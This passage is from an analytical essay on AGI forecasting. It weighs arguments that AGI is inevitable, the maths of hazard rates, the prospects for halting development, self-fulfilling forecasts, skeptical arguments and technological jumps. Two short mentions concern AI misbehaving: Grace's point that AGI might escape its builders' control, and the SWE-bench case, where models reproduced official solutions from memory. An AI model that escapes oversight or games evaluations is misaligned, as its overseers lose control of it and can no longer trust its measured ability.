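Bostrom bases the conjecture on the idea that neglected technologies become easier to develop. As instruments and scientific understanding improve, a project that once needed a huge effort may need only a tiny one, so it matters less and less whether anyone makes it a priority. He presents this as plausible and lists ways it could fail. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach even with endless effort, or people might never develop the one technology that would provide it. He also allows that development might stop.

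Chalmers (2010) gives the most exact version of this view in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for human-level intelligence or better, "AI+" for intelligence beyond that of any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
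4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Only the first premise matters for the arrival of AGI. Chalmers supports it partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The next group of skeptics denies one or another of these steps.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He does not define it as anything that would stop the singularity, because that would make his conclusion little more than the claim that the singularity will happen unless something stops it. His narrower definition still covers a great deal. He thinks the likeliest defeaters are motivational, with people deciding not to build such systems or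 stopping others from doing so. His argument is about what people will be able to do, and it leaves open whether they will do it.

Company leaders have been less guarded. Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He also argued that other companies would build it almost as fast if one held back, and that authoritarian countries would continue if the democracies stopped.

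### What "certain to come eventually" predicts

A forecast should give a date, a probability or at least some observation that would count against it. Arguments that AGI is inevitable differ a lot in whether they do this.

| Argument | Date | Probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | He would "be surprised" by any other date | No superhuman intelligence by 2030, or hardware progress leveling off |
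| Competition | None | None | Every group able to build AGI stops, and none restarts |
| Kurzweil | Several, including a brain's worth of computing for $1,000 around 2023 | None, since he presents the trend as a law | Missed dates |
| Bostrom | None | None | A possible capability that people never obtain, however long they try |
| Chalmers | Within centuries | Over 50% for human-level AI before 2100 | Centuries without AI and without a defeater |
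| Altman and Amodei | None in the claims above | "Probably", in Amodei's case | Nothing specific |

Vinge and Chalmers agree about where AI is heading, but that belief is compatible with very different dates. Vinge would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030, while Chalmers, writing in 2010, would be surprised by even human-level AI before about 2040. They differ because Vinge relied on hardware trends, while Chalmers thought the bottleneck was software.

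The view that AGI is inevitable has also persisted after earlier predicted dates passed. Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s and thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. This was a real forecast, and no such machine was built in that time, but later writers kept Good's argument and gave new dates.

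If the hazard rate, or yearly chance of arrival, is a constant h, the chance that AGI still does not exist after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. This shrinks toward zero for any h above zero, so arrival is eventually certain. The median wait depends on h and is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h) years.

| Hazard per year | Median wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1% | 10% |
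| 1% | 69 years | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Three people who each assumed one of these hazard rates could all truthfully say that AGI is inevitable, even though one of them should be preparing for it now and another could leave that to distant descendants. Ten years without AGI would be about 2.6 times as likely under an annual hazard of 1% as under one of 10%, so it would be modest evidence for the lower rate. It would not be evidence against inevitability.

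A prediction without a date can still be worth making. Bostrom points out that predictions do not always get harder the further ahead they look. For example, it may be difficult to say where a traveler will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five. Believing that AGI will come eventually might affect decisions about institutions meant to last for centuries.

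AGI is certain to arrive eventually only if the hazard, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, does not fall too quickly. If the hazard is 5% this year and falls by a tenth every year after that, perhaps because funding shrinks or the remaining problems are harder, AGI has only about a 40% chance of ever arriving, even though the hazard never reaches zero. The premise that development will not stop therefore has to mean that the hazard will not decline like this.

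AGI is inevitable only if nothing can permanently end the effort to build it. If every year brings a 1% chance of AGI and a 1% chance of a catastrophe or ban that permanently ends AI development, AGI has an even chance of ever arriving. If the yearly chance of AGI is 10% instead, its chance of ever arriving rises to about 91%. So AGI is closer to inevitable if it is near, because there is less time for something to prevent it. People who call it inevitable without giving a date often assume that it is coming soon. The LEAP experts evidently did not think AGI was certain to arrive this century, since their median forecast was an 80% chance before 2100.

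According to a favorable review, Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence*, Erik Larson argues in his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has given good grounds for thinking that AGI must come, though he does not claim that it is impossible. Some of the review's evidence is out of date, such as its assertion that machines do no better than chance at working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, but the logical point does not depend on that evidence. Failing to prove AGI impossible leaves its probability above zero, and recent progress raises it a good deal, but neither makes it 100%.

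### How Kurzweil's dates have turned out

Kurzweil deserves credit for publishing numbers. He estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He then projected how much computing $1,000 would buy.

His model has a simple core. Computing power is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available. This alone produces ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. Fitted to twentieth-century machines, his formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y is:

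C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023, which is why Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing around then. But in 2023 Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090, cost about $1,600 and did roughly 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, so $1,000 bought about 400 times less computing than he predicted. The card is around eight times faster at the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks, and by that fairer comparison the shortfall is still about fiftyfold. His prediction was six to nine years too early if computing per dollar doubles every year, as he assumed, and eleven to seventeen years too early if it doubles every two years.

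His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. He expected one to match the brain by 2010, which he took to require 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. China's Tianhe-2 was the first machine in the TOP500 ranking to exceed that speed, in 2013.

None of this helps much in predicting when AGI will arrive, because the target is so vague. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing power span orders of magnitude, depending on what people measure and how. The missed predictions matter because Kurzweil presented the growth as a law and said its rate would keep rising.

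His broader claims are harder to check. He wrote that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001, but no such figure can be tested, because nobody has a way of measuring a year of progress. He appears to have assumed that the rate doubles every decade and counted each decade at its final speed: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rose smoothly instead, the total would be nearer 15,000.

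Kurzweil's predictions about everyday technology have mostly failed. Volunteers recruited through the forum LessWrong scored his 1999 predictions about 2019. Slashdot reports that they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Several of the false ones were about virtual reality, including one that phone calls would have three-dimensional images so good that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room.

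He was much closer on language. In 2001 he expected that by the second decade of the century computers would read on their own, and understand and model what they had read. People could then have them read all the world's literature. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and training a language model is fairly close to what he described. But he expected intelligent software to come mainly from copying the brain, with the help of scanning robots the size of blood cells by 2030, and today's AI wasn't developed that way.

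Two sources describe Ray Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 differently. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes a forecast, backed by a $20,000 bet with computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, that an AI will be able to pass as human by then. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. A chatbot might pass as human while being unable to do most jobs, so Kurzweil could win his bet and still be wrong about AGI.

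Still, 2029 looked absurdly early to most researchers when he chose it, and some forecasters now expect AGI sooner. If AGI arrives by then, he will have been right about the importance of cheap computing and largely wrong about the software. His forecast would be a real success, but it would not show that AGI was inevitable, just as a correct forecast of rain does not show that it had to rain.

The systems scientist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, has long argued that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-shaped curve for endless growth. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curve takes to level off. But fitting S-curves is no more reliable. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 Modis expected internet use to stabilize at around 72% of people, while in the US it is now about 92% and still rising.

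The more serious problem for Kurzweil's law is that progress may need ever more effort. Fisher and Severini cite economic research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. The number of researchers, or the money behind them, would then have to double every 13 years to keep progress at the same pace. Growth can continue like this for a long time, but only if people keep choosing to pay for it.

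### Whether people could stop

Every argument for inevitability therefore assumes that people will keep trying to build AGI. *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, a forum post whose writer thinks AGI is nearly inevitable, raises the objection that a field advances only while dedicated people with enough free time work on it. The post suggests that halving AI funding could delay AGI from 2030 to 2060, which seems too long. The post dates from about 2021, so if progress were proportional to funding, the nine-year wait would double to eighteen years and AGI would arrive around 2039. Even that nine-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone alive now.

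Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, made the best-known argument that people can hold back a technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists many technologies that people have slowed or mostly left alone. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then agreed on rules for them. Many countries restricted nuclear power, fracking and genetically modified food. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A for about thirty years, although the infection kills some 500,000 people a year. Researchers have barely pursued geoengineering, human cloning or genetic changes to human embryos.

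Grace finds the genetic modification of people an especially telling example, because it could make a country more competitive, yet countries avoid it without a treaty that binds them all. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He went to prison, and no race followed. His case counts against the view that a technology becomes unstoppable as soon as one person is willing to use it.

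The usual reply is that none of these technologies offered rewards comparable to those of AGI. Cloning a person would earn a company very little, and the benefits of genetically modified children would take decades to appear. AGI could bring enormous profits and military power within a few years, and its development would yield useful products at every step. Some of the examples were also temporary delays rather than lasting restraint. Recombinant DNA research soon resumed and became the basis of a large industry, which is consistent with Bostrom's conjecture.

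I think this reply explains well why restraint would be harder for AI, but it is weaker as proof that restraint would fail. Grace answers that the reward depends on what happens to the winner. If AGI is likely to escape its builders' control, the first to build it gains nothing, and the situation is more like a race to commit suicide than an arms race. So the competitive argument depends on what the competitors believe about the danger, and those beliefs can change.

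Whether AGI gets built also depends on how independently the groups that could build it make their decisions. Suppose there are ten such groups and each has a 90% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it falls further with more groups. If a treaty or a shared scare leads them all to make the same decision, the chance that all ten hold back could be close to 90%. Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, but he gave no reason why such governments could not act together.

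One company can do little alone, as a recent case shows. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

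Forecasters at the AI Futures Project then modeled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). They estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay's length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's staff can keep working on better methods while the big training run waits, and its competitors do not have to wait.

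The estimate supports part of what Amodei wrote in January, that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast if one company held back. But he has also shown that a leading company can choose to slow down despite heavy competition, even when no accident or law forces it to. And the effect of one company's delay is a poor guide to what would happen if its competitors stopped too.

Several proposals would restrict AI development. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement that would cap the computing power of training runs and monitor large clusters of AI chips. In the US Congress, a discussion draft called the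 SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If it became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Chips are the obvious thing to control, since few companies can make the best ones and large data centers are hard to hide. But a fixed cap on computing would become less effective over time. A commenter on the forum post cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every 16 months. At that rate, it would fall about 180-fold in ten years, so a system that initially took far more computing than the cap allowed could eventually be trained well within it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft therefore also restricts some research on algorithms, though that restriction would be much harder to police.

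The best argument left for inevitability is that a halt has to last for as long as AGI is dangerous, while AGI gets easier to build every year and only has to be built once. This is a version of Bostrom's point about neglected technologies. Anyone who thinks a halt would eventually fail can reasonably expect AGI in the end, but they should still expect it much later with a halt than without one. That delay matters for forecasting because most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know about the next few decades.

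### How forecasts change what they predict

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives, because it can influence how much investors spend, where researchers work and what governments allow.

Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as the standard example. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The US semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps around this pace, which helped companies and governments plan research and investment together. Moore said the law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep close to this pace. The history of computing is therefore weaker evidence for Kurzweil's law than it looks, since the regular growth came partly from people who expected it and worked to achieve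 it.

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AGI works much the same way. People who are sure that somebody will build it have a strong reason to try to be first, and each new competitor gives the others more reason to hurry. They conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

I think "largely" is too strong. Companies would spend heavily on AI that was merely useful, and belief would not produce AGI if the technical problems were too hard. But belief can change the pace, and it may matter most to the premise that nobody can stop. If each government thinks a treaty is hopeless, none will put much effort into negotiating one, and the lack of a treaty will then seem to confirm their view.

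Forecasters can also pick up their beliefs from earlier forecasts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil as a basis for dates and used expert surveys instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents had already absorbed those arguments. The more recent of the surveys had a response rate of 31%, and about 68% of its respondents came from conferences run by the survey's organizers. AI Impacts avoids relying on organizers' conferences by inviting authors from published lists, but the experts in any survey will already have heard that AGI is coming.

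Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Suppose the true chance of AGI within ten years depends on the chance p that a widely trusted forecast gives it. If the forecast mainly attracts money, the true chance might be 20% + 0.5p. A forecast of 80% then produces a true chance of 60%, so the forecast is too high even though it made AGI more likely. If the forecast mainly frightens governments into acting, the true chance might be 60% − 0.5p, and a forecast of 80% produces a true chance of 20%. In both cases, only a forecast of 40% would match the true chance.

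In practice a forecast probably has both effects, and nobody knows which is larger. Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts to attract funding and talent, and also to signal that regulation is urgent. They warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. A group of forecasters who agree may therefore be less reliable than their number suggests.

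The best remedy is for forecasters to state what they assume about policy. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, as long as development continues, each year brings a 10% chance of AGI if it hasn't already arrived. The median wait is then 6.6 years. If the forecaster also sees a 20% chance that governments are about to stop all progress toward AGI for ten years, the median wait rises to 9.3 years, and the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 65% to 52%. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could therefore appear to disagree because one assumes that development continues and the other includes the chance of a halt.

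Many current forecasts only partly account for the choices people might make about AGI. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, but predicting what will actually happen also requires the probability of such a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how the dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. If a government wants to know whether a particular law would lower the chance of AGI by some year from 20% to 10% or only to 19%, the 20% estimate alone is of limited use.

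## The view that AGI is far off or may never come

People who doubt that AGI is coming soon may mean different things. Some think nobody can build it. Others think it is possible but that today's methods, which learn from enormous amounts of data, will not produce it. Still others expect AI to become very capable but to change the economy slowly, over decades.

Skeptics and their critics often conflate claims that affect a forecast differently. If AGI is impossible, its probability is zero at every date. If current methods are inadequate, the date moves later by however long it takes to find better ones. Slow adoption barely changes the date, unless the forecaster's definition of AGI requires people to be using it.

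### The proof that learning human behavior is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical proof to argue that creating AGI by machine learning would take more time and data than anyone could ever have. They don't think AGI is impossible in principle, because they accept that the mind is a kind of computation.

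In computer science, a problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Intractable problems quickly become impractical to solve as they grow. If the steps double with every bit added to the description of a situation, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for a description of 100 bits, which is about a dozen letters of text.

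Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can keep drawing examples of human behavior, all free of error, and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Each example is a pair (s, b), in which s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. The pairs come from a probability distribution D. The engineer has to find a program A, no larger than some limit K, that satisfies:

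Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviors, Bₛ is the set of behaviors a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 5 behaviors out of 100 are human-like, guessing at random succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than a fixed power of n. The same limit applies to the learning method's chance of success, so the method may fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

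They show that a fast solution to it would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a solver sees strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program below a certain size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to work out which. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable, given assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The argument then goes as follows:

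1. Suppose that somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviors.
3. Run the method many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that no program beats chance.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist.

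Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in easy tests but behaves very differently in hard ones. They also conclude that AGI cannot be inevitable in the foreseeable future, because nobody can be sure of finding something they have no practical way to search for.

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. The strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern a computer can generate quickly, including scrambled codes that resemble nothing people do. The proof therefore rules out a method that can learn every such pattern, but building AGI requires a method that can learn human behavior, which is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example,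 and their sentences mostly follow a grammar.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behavior" in the proof with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The substitution works because nothing in the proof's mathematics refers to people. The same steps would then prove that computers cannot feasibly learn to label those photographs, though neural networks were doing so well by 2012. They would even prove that computers cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

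Those networks succeeded partly because their design included assumptions, called inductive biases, that suited natural images. A method whose biases suit human behavior might learn it well and still fail on scrambled codes.

Showing that human behavior itself includes unlearnable patterns might repair the proof. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms produce output that looks random. But Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, and the training data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier.

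The journal that published the proof has since published this objection, and van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though it doesn't show that human behavior is learnable. According to *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), the proof still shows, more modestly, that under standard assumptions computers can quickly generate some patterns that systems like language models cannot learn. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

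Children are another difficulty for the proof, because they learn to behave like people in a few years from a limited number of examples. The natural explanation is that their brains start with the right biases, but that would mean the right biases make the problem tractable. Guerzhoy makes a related argument about evolution. A physical process on Earth produced people, so if producing them is intractable, either a widely held assumption of computer science is false or the Earth was extraordinarily lucky. This argument is of limited help to engineers, since evolution had billions of years.

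Even a sound proof would not rule out AGI as most forecasters define it. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program that behaves as people do, while LEAP's definition requires one that does people's work at least as well as they do. A program that gave better legal advice than any lawyer would meet LEAP's standard for legal work, even though it would imitate a lawyer poorly.

### The argument from complex systems

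Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI by any method. The paper defends a book they first published in 2022. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence because people and their surroundings are complex systems that never settle into a fixed pattern.

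The argument's technical core is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, the money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But someone who keeps playing will typically lose about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, and the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95.

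Guarantees about a machine learning model's performance hold only if the future resembles its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic, so a model trained on past behavior can always encounter situations those guarantees don't cover. That is true, but people have no guarantee of performing well in new situations either. A non-ergodic process can also be very easy to model, as the gamble shows. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this simple case doesn't generalize to real complex systems, but they don't prove that no useful model of those systems can exist.

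Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, raised this objection to the first edition of the book. He grants for the sake of argument that nobody can model the brain perfectly, and asks why AGI would need a perfect model. People manage with partial and often mistaken ideas of the world. A self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, a much lower standard than having none.

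Rapaport also notices that the book moves from "no existing mathematics can do this" to "no mathematics can", and that it supports the stronger claim with the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. The 2026 paper has the same weakness. It correctly says that nobody could measure all of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain, but this matters only if engineers have to copy a brain.

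Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive about benchmarks, although their main example is ambiguous. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test on which the best models scored about 80%. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

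Benchmark scores can overstate AI's ability when models have memorized solutions, and understate it when tests reject correct answers. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, 82 were flawed. If models could pass those 82 only by memorizing solutions, the highest possible score without memorization would be about 84%. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test doesn't show that the ability is missing, and that models keep improving on tests designed to prevent memorization.

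### The argument that AI learns too inefficiently

Many more researchers believe that AGI is possible but that current methods won't be enough. Some point to missing ideas and to a measurable weakness, which is that AI needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing.

LeCun's comparison of children with language models relied on what children see. If only words are counted, a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million, and a large language model trains on more than 100,000 times as many. Even *The New Associationism* (2026), which takes AI seriously as a model of how people learn, lists this gap among the profound differences between AI systems and human minds. It also notes that AI uses learning algorithms with no known counterpart in biology and fails in ways that people don't. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) looks to cognitive science for a remedy.

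*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) raised the objection before ChatGPT existed. It challenged AI researchers to match people on tasks such as the video game Frostbite using no more training data than people need. The best-known game-playing program of the time did much worse than the human player, even though it had practiced for about 924 hours and the human for two.

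Some people at the center of the field now say much the same. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practiced 10,000 hours for programming contests but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practiced for 100. He thought this weakness called for new methods, but still expected AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

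The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, had argued in June 2025 that AI's main weakness as a worker is that it doesn't improve on the job. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away, and giving the next student written notes on the mistakes. No student would learn to play well this way, however good the notes were. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does.

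How much inefficient learning matters depends on the skill. If an AI needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person, but a company trains it once and runs a million copies, the practice per copy is a hundredth of what each human worker needs. For widely shared skills with plenty of data, such as programming, inefficient learning mostly makes training more expensive. It is a much more serious obstacle when little data exists, as with the habits of one firm's clients or a new research field with only a dozen experiments.

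Several predictions based on AI's weaknesses have already failed:

- In their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith called it impossible even to begin collecting the data for a neural network that could respond appropriately throughout any conversation. ChatGPT came out the same year. Rapaport thinks that it arguably does this, though he denies that it understands what it is saying.
- Critics in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots". Guerzhoy reads this as a comparison with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of earlier ones and therefore cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers. Language models now prove new theorems.
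- In 2021 a program called EfficientZero slightly exceeded human performance on the median game in a set of 26 Atari games, after about two hours of play on each.
- In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a solver can learn a new rule from a few examples. GPT-3 solved none of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved up to 87.5%, though at far greater expense than paying a person. Chollet has since released harder versions.

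Skeptics are still right that AI learns inefficiently, but these failures show that they have been poor judges of which tasks this would put out of reach. Companies have repeatedly made up for this inefficiency with more data, more computing power and better training methods, so anyone who thinks that will soon stop working needs a reason that did not apply equally well in 2020.

### The argument that AI will change the economy slowly

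In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will be transformative, but call it normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. They predict that it will remain a tool under human control and that its largest effects will take decades.

They distinguish between methods, products and adoption. A method is a technical advance, such as a better way to train a model. A product makes a method useful and reliable enough for some purpose. Adoption requires people to start using the product, and often requires changes to how organizations work and to the rules about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Progress at one stage can be quick while the next is slow.

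ChatGPT was a striking new product, but its methods were mostly months or years old, and the many people who adopted it used it little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, output per hour would rise by about 0.1% to 0.9%.

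They offer electricity as a historical example. Nearly forty years after the first central power station, electric power had done little for factory productivity. Factories had used one steam engine to drive every machine through shafts and belts, and owners who simply replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

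Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), writing that no level of capability would have sudden economic effects when a company reached it. In a September 2025 guide to their original essay, they stressed that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable. They also cited Sam Altman's figures on the use of reasoning models, one of the largest recent advances in methods. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced these models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using one on a typical day.

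Measurements of AI's economic effects mostly fit this view so far. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours by 2024, ruling out average effects of more than a percent or two. In *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, less than half a percent a year.

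There are exceptions. In August 2025, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported from US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other work. Other economists have questioned how much of the fall was due to AI. Programming is changing faster than most work, but there too the need for people limits the pace. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for outages at Amazon in March 2026, but concede that AI is very effective at programming if somebody carefully reviews the results.

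Most of these figures are for chatbots, and a survey from the start of 2026 predates the agents that companies released later that year. More fundamentally, AGI might not spread the way electricity did. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an AI that could do any remote job might fit into an organization much as a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the AI would still need the firm's unwritten knowledge, and that someone would still have to be liable for its mistakes.

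Slow adoption in hospitals and factories is also weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. AI companies adopt their own models almost immediately, and METR's estimate that AI accounted for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that adoption at these companies affects the date most. Someone could accept everything in *AI as Normal Technology* about the wider economy and still expect a system that meets LEAP's definition by 2030.

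### What would change their minds

Van Rooij and colleagues name no observation that would count against their conclusion. They say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough, so it is hard to see what result would change their minds. Their proof can at least be criticized on mathematical grounds, as Guerzhoy showed.

Landgrebe and Smith expect AI to fail tests whose problems are constantly renewed, absent from the training data, and impossible for companies to optimize for. But they don't say that they would change their minds if AI passed. They are also confident that companies will learn to optimize for any test of reliability in changing conditions, so they could dismiss any good result.

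People who object that AI learns inefficiently are much clearer about what it would have to do. Lake and colleagues wanted AI to learn from little data and to adapt what it has learned to new goals. A person who knows the video game Frostbite, for instance, can immediately try to get the lowest possible score. Patel is waiting for AI that learns on the job as a person does. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

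Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction is wrong, that would undermine their view that human abilities are close to the limit on such tasks, though adoption of AI could still be slow. In November 2025, they agreed in a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project that sufficiently strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future.

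## Do AI capabilities really jump?

People who project trends expect AI to keep improving at a fairly steady pace, while people who think AGI needs a breakthrough expect at least one sudden change. In the past, some technologies improved gradually for centuries, and a few made a century's worth of progress in a day.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, tried to count the sudden cases. Its researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They received about ninety suggestions and studied 38 trends for which they could find data, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. For each new record in a steadily rising trend,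 they calculated:

size of jump = (new record − previous record) / earlier progress per year − years since the previous record

For exponential trends they did the same with percentage growth. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years of earlier progress, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, including the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Another 53 events caused jumps that were smaller or less certain.

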